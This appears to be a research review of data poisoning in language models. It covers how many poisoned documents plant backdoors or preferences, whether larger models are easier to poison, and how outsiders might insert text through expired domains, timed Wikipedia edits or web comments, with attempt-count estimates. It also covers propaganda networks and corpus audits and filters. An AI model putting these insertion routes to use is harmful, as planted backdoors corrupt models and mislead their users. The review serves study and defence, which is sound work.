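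The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2,000 in documents, but Hu and colleagues tested their largest model with the ordinary trigger only at 250 and 500,000 documents. The smallest number that reliably plants this action could be anywhere in that range. In the two smaller models, 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger had no remaining effect after post-training, which suggests that the minimum is not near the bottom of the range, at least for models of that size.

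The 1.4% for the rare trigger is a real but very small effect. It comes from a single run, in which the agent produced about 22 planted commands in 32,000 attempts, and none on the same tasks without the trigger. A run with 20 times as many documents had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%. So a few thousand documents can make a finished agent take a harmful action on rare occasions, but there is no evidence yet that they can make it do so reliably.

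For gibberish the gap is much narrower. Zhang and colleagues saw clear persistence when poisoned text made up 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or 1 million tokens, but not at a tenth of that amount. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues fall between these two doses in total tokens. They look less sufficient by document count, because Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were at most about 300 tokens each, so even the smaller dose contained more than 300 of them. A gibberish backdoor from 250 long documents could quite plausibly survive ordinary post-training, but Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through it.

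It is unclear whether the agents never learned the link from the 250 documents or lost it during post-training. Testing the pretrained models in a format they could already handle, such as plain text, could have shown which.

Commercial training may also weaken a planted behaviour more than the training in these experiments did. Supervised fine-tuning in the agent experiment used at most about 3 billion tokens, counting repeats, whereas post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion. Many developers also add a mid-training stage, and Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. If the text in that stage is clean, the model trains for longer after the last poisoned document, and in the Pythia runs further clean training alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

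## Whether larger models are easier or harder to poison

In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, larger models more often retained the planted action after post-training. If that trend continues, today's leading models, which are far larger than any in that experiment, would be the easiest to poison. Other experiments have found the opposite trend or none, partly because "larger models are easier to poison" can mean several things.

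### Fixed count, fixed share and what remains afterwards

An attacker may be able to plant only a certain number of documents, however large the model and its corpus become. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked almost equally well on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

Other bad text, such as propaganda, may grow in proportion to the web. If so, its share of the corpus stays the same, and a larger model that trains on more data also trains on more of this text. An experiment with a fixed percentage of poisoned data fits this case better, but it gives larger models more poisoned documents, which could make them look more vulnerable than they are.

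Neither comparison settles what is left after post-training. A larger model might pick up a behaviour quickly and then lose it just as quickly.

Fine-tuning experiments usually give every model the same dataset, so the number and proportion of poisoned examples don't vary between models. But the models often come from different families, with different pretraining data and safety training, and in those cases the experiments don't isolate the effect of size.

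### Fine-tuning models of many sizes

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* provides the broadest evidence that larger models are easier to poison. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and poisoned 25 to 100 of the 5,000 examples in each training set. They tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

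The researchers scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and used the difference to measure how much it had learned. Larger models learned more on average. If the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmful requests, where scores run from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 more on the Biden questions, where they run from −1 to 1. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

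The Gemma 2 family was an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poison. The researchers put the probability that this reverse trend is real at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for the Biden questions, after correcting for having singled out the family once they had seen the results. Gemma 2's developers may have made the larger versions unusually robust, or the 2-billion-parameter version may be unusually vulnerable. The researchers also mention distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, as a possible cause.

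The scores also depend on ability. An answer to a harmful request scores higher if it is specific and convincing, and insecure code scores higher if it is otherwise good. A large model would therefore score differently from a small one even if both had become equally willing to misbehave. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning does little to correct this, because a model that refuses will score close to zero however able it is.

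It is also unclear whether the trend holds for very small shares of poisoned data. After one pass through the data, the effect of model size shrank at lower poisoning rates for two of the three datasets. In later passes, this pattern disappeared for one and reversed for the other. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, thousands of times the share that 250 documents make up in a large corpus.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned preference training instead and tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One attack used 3% of the data to train a model to mention a chosen company, politician or topic when a trigger was present. The other used 5% to train it to prefer worse answers when the trigger was present. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family with more than one size. The first measure is the increase in how often answers mention the planted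 name, and the second is the drop in an automated quality score.

| Family | Parameters | Increase in mentions | Drop in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 → 32 billion | 8 → 54 | 16 → 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 → 14 billion | 37 → 82 | 24 → 29 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 billion | 10 → 15 | 13 → 17 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 billion | 11 → 9 | 20 → 25 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 → 9 billion | 2 → 1 | 24 → 27 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 billion | 67 → 12 | 20 → 24 |

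Fu and colleagues conclude that greater size does not reliably protect a model and that its effect varies between families. The results of the first attack fit this conclusion well, since success rose with size in three families and fell in three. In the second attack, however, the larger model did worse in all six. This may again partly reflect ability, because a model that normally gives better answers can decline more.

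Model size also mattered far less than the choice of trigger. Changing the trigger raised the success rate for one planted company name in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from about 5% to 97%.

Earlier results were mixed too. According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Wan and colleagues made a model with 770 million parameters misjudge 40% of negative texts, while versions with 3 and 11 billion misjudged nearly all of them. But when they poisoned the models to make them fail at new tasks, the largest was the least affected.

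### Results above 13 billion parameters

Several experiments from 2026 include models larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, but all of them poisoned fine-tuning data. The largest model appears in *ToxScreen*, for which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test ways of finding hidden triggers. They started from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and usually poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data. They found no consistent pattern by size.

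The six models come from four families, but three are versions of Llama 3, so comparing those three by size is somewhat fairer. The strongest backdoor for complying with harmful requests worked 38% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 82% at 8 billion and 40% at 70 billion. For a backdoor that made answers hostile in tone, the rates were 83%, 71% and 8%. But hostility towards one named person, triggered only by mentioning that person, appeared at least 95% of the time at all three sizes.

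In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison made a model mention a chosen year, animal, place or name in one kind of writing, such as poems. Across 864 combinations of model, task and type of poison, model size was the weakest predictor of success among the six factors they compared. Its correlation with success was 0.05 after they controlled for the others, which could have been chance. The writing task, the length of the text and the number of times the poisoned examples repeated the planted word mattered much more.

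How the researchers trained the models mattered even more. Training small adapters gave an average success rate of 43%, while training all the parameters gave under 5%. They suggest that the poison's influence is more concentrated in an adapter. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high for adapters, which could explain much of the gap. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also fine-tuned its models with adapters, so the trend it found may not hold for pretraining, which changes every parameter.

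Comparisons within one model family more often suggest that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 needed fewer poisoned examples at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), the average success rate of three backdoors in Qwen coding models rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also found that attack success rose with model size in models that reason before answering.

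Differences between model families may therefore hide a real effect of size. But much of the evidence from within families comes from Qwen models, and even there the trend is inconsistent. In both *PoisonBench* and *PoisonForge*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to poison than its 32-billion-parameter counterpart.

### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch, which removes the differences in pretraining that complicate the fine-tuning studies. They used five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

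The poison favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the favoured company for different reasons, such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these in the training data and used the other 20 as a test, which compared the probability the model gave each answer with the probability it gave the same answer with the company names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

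They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, before and after this fine-tuning. The figure in brackets is the part of the effect that remained.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
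| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every model size when poison made up 0.1% of the data, and it grew nearly fourfold with size at 0.001%. The effect at 0.1% may have reached a ceiling, since no model scored above 74%. After fine-tuning, larger models had lost more of the effect at every share of poison. The fall in the retained effect from 40% to under 15% applies only to the highest share. At the lowest share, the smallest model kept 60% and the largest 21%, but they ended up with similar effects because the largest had started with a much stronger one. The averages cover three pairs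 of companies with 20 test texts each, so differences of a point or two mean little.

At the same share of poisoned text, the largest model trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because it trained on 20 times as much text. The results still allow a rough comparison at a fixed number of poisoned tokens, because a small model at one share trained on nearly the same number as a model about ten times as large at a tenth of that share.

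| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Effect before fine-tuning | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million → 709 million | 9.5 → 11.1 | 5.5 → 1.5 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million → 1.3 billion | 16.0 → 11.2 | 5.3 → 2.3 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million → 709 million | 18.6 → 17.6 | 7.4 → 2.7 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million → 1.3 billion | 20.1 → 18.7 | 5.6 → 3.3 |

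Before fine-tuning, three of the four comparisons show almost no change, although the larger model had about ten times as much clean text. This resembles the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish. The result is surprising for a preference with no trigger, since clean text about the two companies should dilute it. The ceiling could mask some dilution, at least in the last two rows. After fine-tuning, the larger model had the weaker preference in all four cases.

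The poison was also repetitive. At about 50 tokens per text, the smallest model trained on each of the 40 texts about 13 times at the lowest share of poison, while the largest trained on each about 26,000 times at the highest share.

Halder and colleagues also held the share fixed, but measured damage to a model's predictions of clean text. They approximated this damage as C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poison. Both C and a were higher for larger models when they compared models at training lengths matched to their size. The higher C means more damage when poison is plentiful, but the higher a means the damage falls faster as ε shrinks. A larger model could therefore be damaged more than a smaller one at a share of 1% but less at 0.001%.

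### What could explain the opposite trends

Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues each poisoned 0.1% of their pretraining data and then post-trained on clean data. The remaining effect was weaker in larger models in one experiment and stronger in the other. The table shows how these two studies and three others on model size differ.

| | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* | Fu and colleagues |
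|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 13 billion | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 1.5 to 72 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion |
| Stage poisoned | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
| Count as size grows | Fixed | Rises 20-fold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Share as size grows | Falls | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Pretraining tokens per parameter | 20 in the main runs | 40 | Falls from 167 to 25 | Varies by model | Varies by model |
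| Variety of poison | Random gibberish | 40 texts, repeated | About 500,000 documents in 50 styles | Up to 100 examples, seen five times | Many edited or swapped answers |
| Behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | Preference, no trigger | Command after a trigger | Harmful answers, bias, insecure code | Planted names, worse answers |
| Later clean training | None | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | None | None |
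| Measure | Perplexity | Relative probability of two answers | Command in at least one of 32 attempts | Graded answers | Mentions, quality score |
| Effect of size | Almost none | Flat or rising before fine-tuning, falling after | Rising after post-training | Mostly rising | Mixed |

The number of poisoned documents cannot explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used more poisoned documents for larger models, which should have made the preference more likely to persist in them.

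The ratio of tokens to parameters might explain at least part of the rise that Hu and colleagues found. Their smallest model trained on 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on 25, so the largest had more capacity for each piece of text. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio constant, so it cannot explain why their larger models lost more of the preference.

The variety of the poison is a plausible cause. A model that sees the same 40 texts thousands of times may tie the preference to their wording and to the kind of web page they appear on. Larger models may be better at keeping such a preference out of the assistant's answers. The results for different document formats hint at this. When the texts had no labels marking them as dialogue, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed none of the preference after fine-tuning, while about two points remained for the two labelled formats. Hu and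 colleagues, by contrast, stated one rule in documents about 10,000 topics, which should make a model more likely to treat the rule as generally true.

The measures could also show different trends even if the models changed in similar ways internally. Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a lenient test. Producing the right command also depends on ability, and larger models may be better at writing it out in full. The results of Hu and colleagues also show only how often the backdoor worked at the end, not how much of it had survived.

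The kind of behaviour may matter most, because clean conversations can counteract a general preference but hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Why faster learning could help or hurt

Larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn as much as smaller ones from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* suggests this is one reason they pick up poison more easily. This explanation fits other results, such as the higher rates of verbatim memorization in larger models. The paper also suggests that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. Testing whether larger models also learn harmless behaviours faster would help distinguish between the two explanations.

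The classifier with one feature can illustrate sample efficiency. Suppose a larger model represents the trigger more distinctly, so that x is 2 instead of 1 when the trigger is present. Each poisoned example then changes the weight twice as much, and the weight has twice as much effect on the output, so at first the model learns the behaviour four times as fast.

But the same efficiency applies to clean examples in post-training. Let e be the model's learning speed, n the number of poisoned documents and k how strongly post-training works against the behaviour. A simple sketch is

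remaining strength ≈ e × n × exp(−e × k)

As learning speed increases, the first part grows and the second shrinks. If post-training has little effect on the behaviour, say with k at 0.1, a model that learns four times as fast as another ends up with a backdoor about three times as strong. If k is 1, the faster model's backdoor is only a fifth as strong as the slower model's.

This would reconcile the two experiments if post-training works against a preference between companies more than against a command that follows a trigger. The difference in learning speed would not have to be large, because the fall from 40% to 14% retained requires e to roughly double while the model grows 20-fold. The sketch also fits the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that larger models kept their backdoors better, although the attempt to reproduce that work found weak evidence of the opposite. But the sketch assumes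 that a model learns from poisoned and clean text with the same efficiency, and nobody has measured k for any of these behaviours.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would train models of several sizes on the same corpus with the same poisoned documents, for example 0.6, 4 and 30 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Half the runs would plant a preference between companies, and the other half would plant a harmless action after a rare trigger. For each behaviour, some runs would repeat 40 texts and others would use thousands of different texts with the same total length. All the models would then go through the same post-training. The researchers would measure both behaviours in the same way before and after post-training, in a format that the pretrained models could handle, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

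If larger models kept more of the triggered action but less of the preference, the best explanation would be that post-training works against the preference but not the action. If they lost both behaviours when the poison consisted of 40 repeated texts and kept both when the texts were varied, variety would be the better explanation. A second set of runs with 20 tokens per parameter at every size would show whether the trend depends on how long the smaller models train.

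Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the 30-billion-parameter run would need about 270 times as much as the largest run by Graf and colleagues, which took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 graphics processors. Many research groups could therefore afford to train the smaller sizes and test whether both trends appear in the same models. The large runs would still be needed to test whether either trend continues towards the size of commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but confirming this would take a larger training budget than they had.

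## Whether outsiders can get enough documents into a training set

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. An outsider can only publish text and hope that it ends up there. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, has to visit the page while the text is on it. The software that reduces the page to plain text has to keep the poisoned passage, and then the developer's filters, which discard most of the web, have to let it through.

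### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten datasets for training image models. To avoid republishing other people's pictures, these datasets listed only web addresses, usually with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures afresh. Some addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought one of those domains could change what later users downloaded. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. They then trained a model on a private copy of that dataset in which they had poisoned 1,000 images, and the model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases.

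They found no sign that anyone had done this. In the two datasets they searched, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. After they contacted dataset owners, six datasets began to publish hashes, which are short fingerprints for checking whether a file has changed. But a strict hash check would also discard many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals.

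Expired domains matter less for language models, because most of their web text comes from stored copies, which a domain's new owner cannot change. The main public source of these copies is Common Crawl, an archive that regularly saves billions of pages.

But a stored copy can also preserve a bad edit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and developers train on these instead of the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who predicted the timing could get edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers worked from past records and made no edits. They expect bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. They notified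 Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for review. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits corrected in time from 50% to 90%.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the data behind Olmo 3, so it would be a poor target if implanting a behaviour required a fixed share of the training data. It would be a good target if 250 documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size, since that is a tiny fraction of the roughly seven million articles in English Wikipedia.

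### From a web comment to a corpus

Graf and colleagues studied a route that covers much more of the web, the comment sections on other people's pages. They examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. The table applies their results to a million crawled pages.

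| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reach them, and the chance of getting through every stage is about 0.13%. Most of the losses have little to do with the poison, because the filters judge whole pages and reject most of them. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, 7.2% of the time.

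Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they failed as a way to get text into training data. Of more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, none contained a text advertisement, and 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser opens the page and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. The researchers then opened 10,000 of the pages in a browser and still found no text written by an advertiser that a crawler could have extracted.

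### How many attempts 250 documents would take

If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of success, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could achieve this. Each randomly chosen page counts as an attempt, but most pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

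The estimate also assumes that every site with comments would accept a new comment and leave it up. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment features had a form open to people without an account. Sites may also have protections that do not show in a saved page, and the researchers did not test live sites because that could have harmed the sites' users. The researchers took their filters from a single open pipeline. Commercial developers do not publish their filters, so the chance that a comment enters their training sets could be higher or much lower.

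The target of 250 is at least as uncertain as the chance of inclusion. Souly and colleagues found it using documents of about 1,680 tokens that taught a gibberish backdoor. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens of poison instead of 420,000. If the amount of text matters, matching the larger total would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempts. The comments were also fluent English, and the filters might be more likely to remove a page containing gibberish.

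Planting a behaviour that depends on the poisoned share of the training data would take an impractical number of comments. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues used to plant a preference between companies was 0.001% of the training tokens. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, that is about 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million surviving comments, and an attacker would have to post about 30 million to get that many through. A monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). If 3.4% of those pages have comments, that is about 68 million pages, and the attacker would need to reach nearly half of them. A small group might therefore manage to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, but probably not a general shift in opinion.

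### Propaganda sites in the archives

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Kremlin websites. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data. According to Riddle Russia, the American Sunlight Project found that the sites had almost no human visitors and inferred that their main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems, a practice known as LLM grooming. This inference about motive is plausible, but it does not show that the method works.

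Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, went further in March 2025, claiming that the articles had entered the training data of leading chatbots and influenced their answers. This is doubtful because Common Crawl's archive held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, according to DFRLab. Developers also run their own crawlers, so the articles may still have had an effect through training, but live web search is a likelier explanation for what the chatbots said a few months later.

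By November 2025 the number had risen to about 40,000. DFRLab could not test whether these pages affect models, because the training data for the open model it used, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ends in December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older articles and checked whether the model continued them word for word.

The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive held no articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, because they loaded only in a browser, like the advertisements, and the crawler saved empty pages. The crawler did save some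 press releases from the same sites, and the model could recite one.

The RT article is good evidence that propaganda can pass a large developer's filters and leave a trace in a trained model. But DFRLab tested only whether the model would recite text, so it is unknown whether the model would repeat the article's claims to a user who asked about Ukraine, or whether Doppelgänger's pages influenced it in other ways.

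DFRLab nevertheless considers it almost certain that the Pravda pages will skew future models, and it cites the 250-document result in support. That result concerned a rare trigger, whereas claims about the war in Ukraine appear alongside a vast amount of other reporting, so their share of the text on the subject probably matters more than their number. The risk is greater on obscure subjects and in languages with little text online. Pravda content could also enter training sets through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that used Pravda sites as sources.

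### What chatbots pick up from live search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add what they find to the prompt. A false page can therefore change an answer without changing the model's parameters. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A day is far too short for a developer to train and release a new model, so the claim must have come from search, not from training data as the post's title suggests.

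The distinction matters because blocking a search result is easy, while removing a behaviour from a trained model is harder. Still, Souly and colleagues greatly weakened backdoors with 50 to 100 corrective examples, so DFRLab's claim that only complete retraining can remove such a behaviour is too strong.

Most of the evidence suggests that Russian propaganda reaches chatbots' answers through search rather than training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little sign in a small test of grooming, the deliberate planting of propaganda for chatbots to repeat. They attribute most references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary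 election. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the claims depend heavily on the questions. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately focused on data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a larger audit that covered both Kremlin narratives and general questions about Ukraine. Leading chatbots repeated propaganda much less often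 than earlier studies had suggested, and when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. None of these audits shows that the Pravda network has changed a trained model.

### State media in training data

The best evidence that outside publishers influence models through training comes from research on state media, whose articles are written for people. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text that matched Chinese state-coordinated news. They found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

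They then gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model additional pretraining on such articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The added documents did change the model's behaviour, but documents concentrated at the end of training have a much stronger effect than the same documents scattered through a corpus. The evidence on commercial models is correlational. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, but this difference could also reflect what ordinary people write under censorship.

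State media can make up a much larger share of the data in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, and found that they made up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur. At such shares, it makes little difference whether implanting a behaviour depends on the number of documents or their share of the data, because both are high.

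### Groups that try to damage AI models

Some people poison data to protest against AI companies. The Reddit community r/poisonai, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. In June the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users an AI summary that repeated several posts' claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. This was again an effect of search, although AdNews describes DuckDuckGo's model as having absorbed the story. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, and Dellinger (2026) reported the error on 25 June in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*. Less than three weeks is too little time for those companies to have trained new models on the posts and released them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the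 group because its posts are clearly satire.

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in the same month, targets model training directly. It asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reported that it was unclear how many would take part, and no one has shown an effect on any model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because developers filter and review their data. The project also aims to make models worse in general, which is harder than implanting a backdoor. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, that kind of damage shrank as the poisoned share of the data fell, so a few hundred pages would achieve almost nothing.

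All these attempts were easy to notice because they involved huge numbers of pages or obvious falsehoods. A backdoor planted with a few hundred documents would involve neither, and the audits described here would miss it unless a question happened to contain the trigger. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that mass publishing has not yet had a dramatic effect on trained models, but weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor.

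## What this means for data curation

Checking a corpus for a planted backdoor by reading some of it is difficult because a developer would have to read so much.

### How large an audit would have to be

Suppose that 250 of a billion documents are poisoned. If auditors read n documents chosen at random, the chance that they miss every poisoned one is about

(1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)^n

This falls to 5% when n is about 12 million. One person reading a document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a century to read them all. For a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion documents, the sample would have to be about 46 million documents.

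A smaller audit can rule out large-scale contamination but not a backdoor. If 10,000 random documents are all clean, the corpus could still contain up to about 300,000 poisoned ones (at 95% confidence). An audit of the same size would easily detect Chinese state media in CulturaX, which should appear in about 160 of every 10,000 Chinese documents.

A language model could read the 12 million documents, which come to about 18 billion tokens. But the formula assumes that the reader recognizes every poisoned document it reads. If it recognizes only one in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large. Finding one poisoned document doesn't remove the other 249, but it may reveal a trigger to search for.

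Auditors can save a lot of work by guessing which kind of page holds the poison. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. If pages with comments made up the same share of the corpus and held all the poison, a random sample of about 400,000 of them would be enough.

### How much a filter has to catch

A filter checks every document instead of a sample. Its recall is the fraction of poisoned documents that it removes. If a crawl contains N poisoned documents and the developer can tolerate L of them, then

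recall needed = 1 − L / N

The table uses a limit of 100 because 100 documents never implanted the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. The right limit for another behaviour could be higher or lower.

| Poisoned documents in the crawl | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

A filter with 90% recall forces an attacker to plant ten times as many documents to get the same number past it. That is a real obstacle for someone who posts them by hand but a small one for someone who automates the work. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Average recall can also mislead, because documents written to one pattern tend to pass or fail together. A filter that catches 90% of poison across many test attacks may still miss everything a particular attacker wrote.

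A filter tuned to catch most poisoned documents will also discard many clean ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of a billion clean documents, it discards 10 million of them to catch perhaps 900 poisoned ones, or about 11,000 for each poisoned document. That is too many for people to review. The loss of data may be acceptable, since developers already discard most of what they crawl. The bigger worry is that a filter that flags unusual text will probably remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, code and writing in small languages.

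O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured this trade-off for a different purpose, removing text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but in the harder version of that test, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the pretraining corpus. Adding a second filter, a small language model that reviewed the flagged documents, cut the share of documents removed from the last stage of training from 9.36% to 4.96%.

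Building and running both filters took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for larger projects. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so a 1-billion-parameter model could read an entire corpus with about 0.5% of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on it.

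These compute requirements suggest that developers have enough computation to filter out poison, but they also need to know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers as examples, while a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has none.

### Measures tested on poisoned data

Deduplication would hinder an attacker who pasted the same passage everywhere, but not one who varied the text around the trigger. Graf and colleagues ran a deduplication filter on pages with planted comments, and it did not affect how many survived. The filter compared whole documents, and comments on different pages are in different documents.

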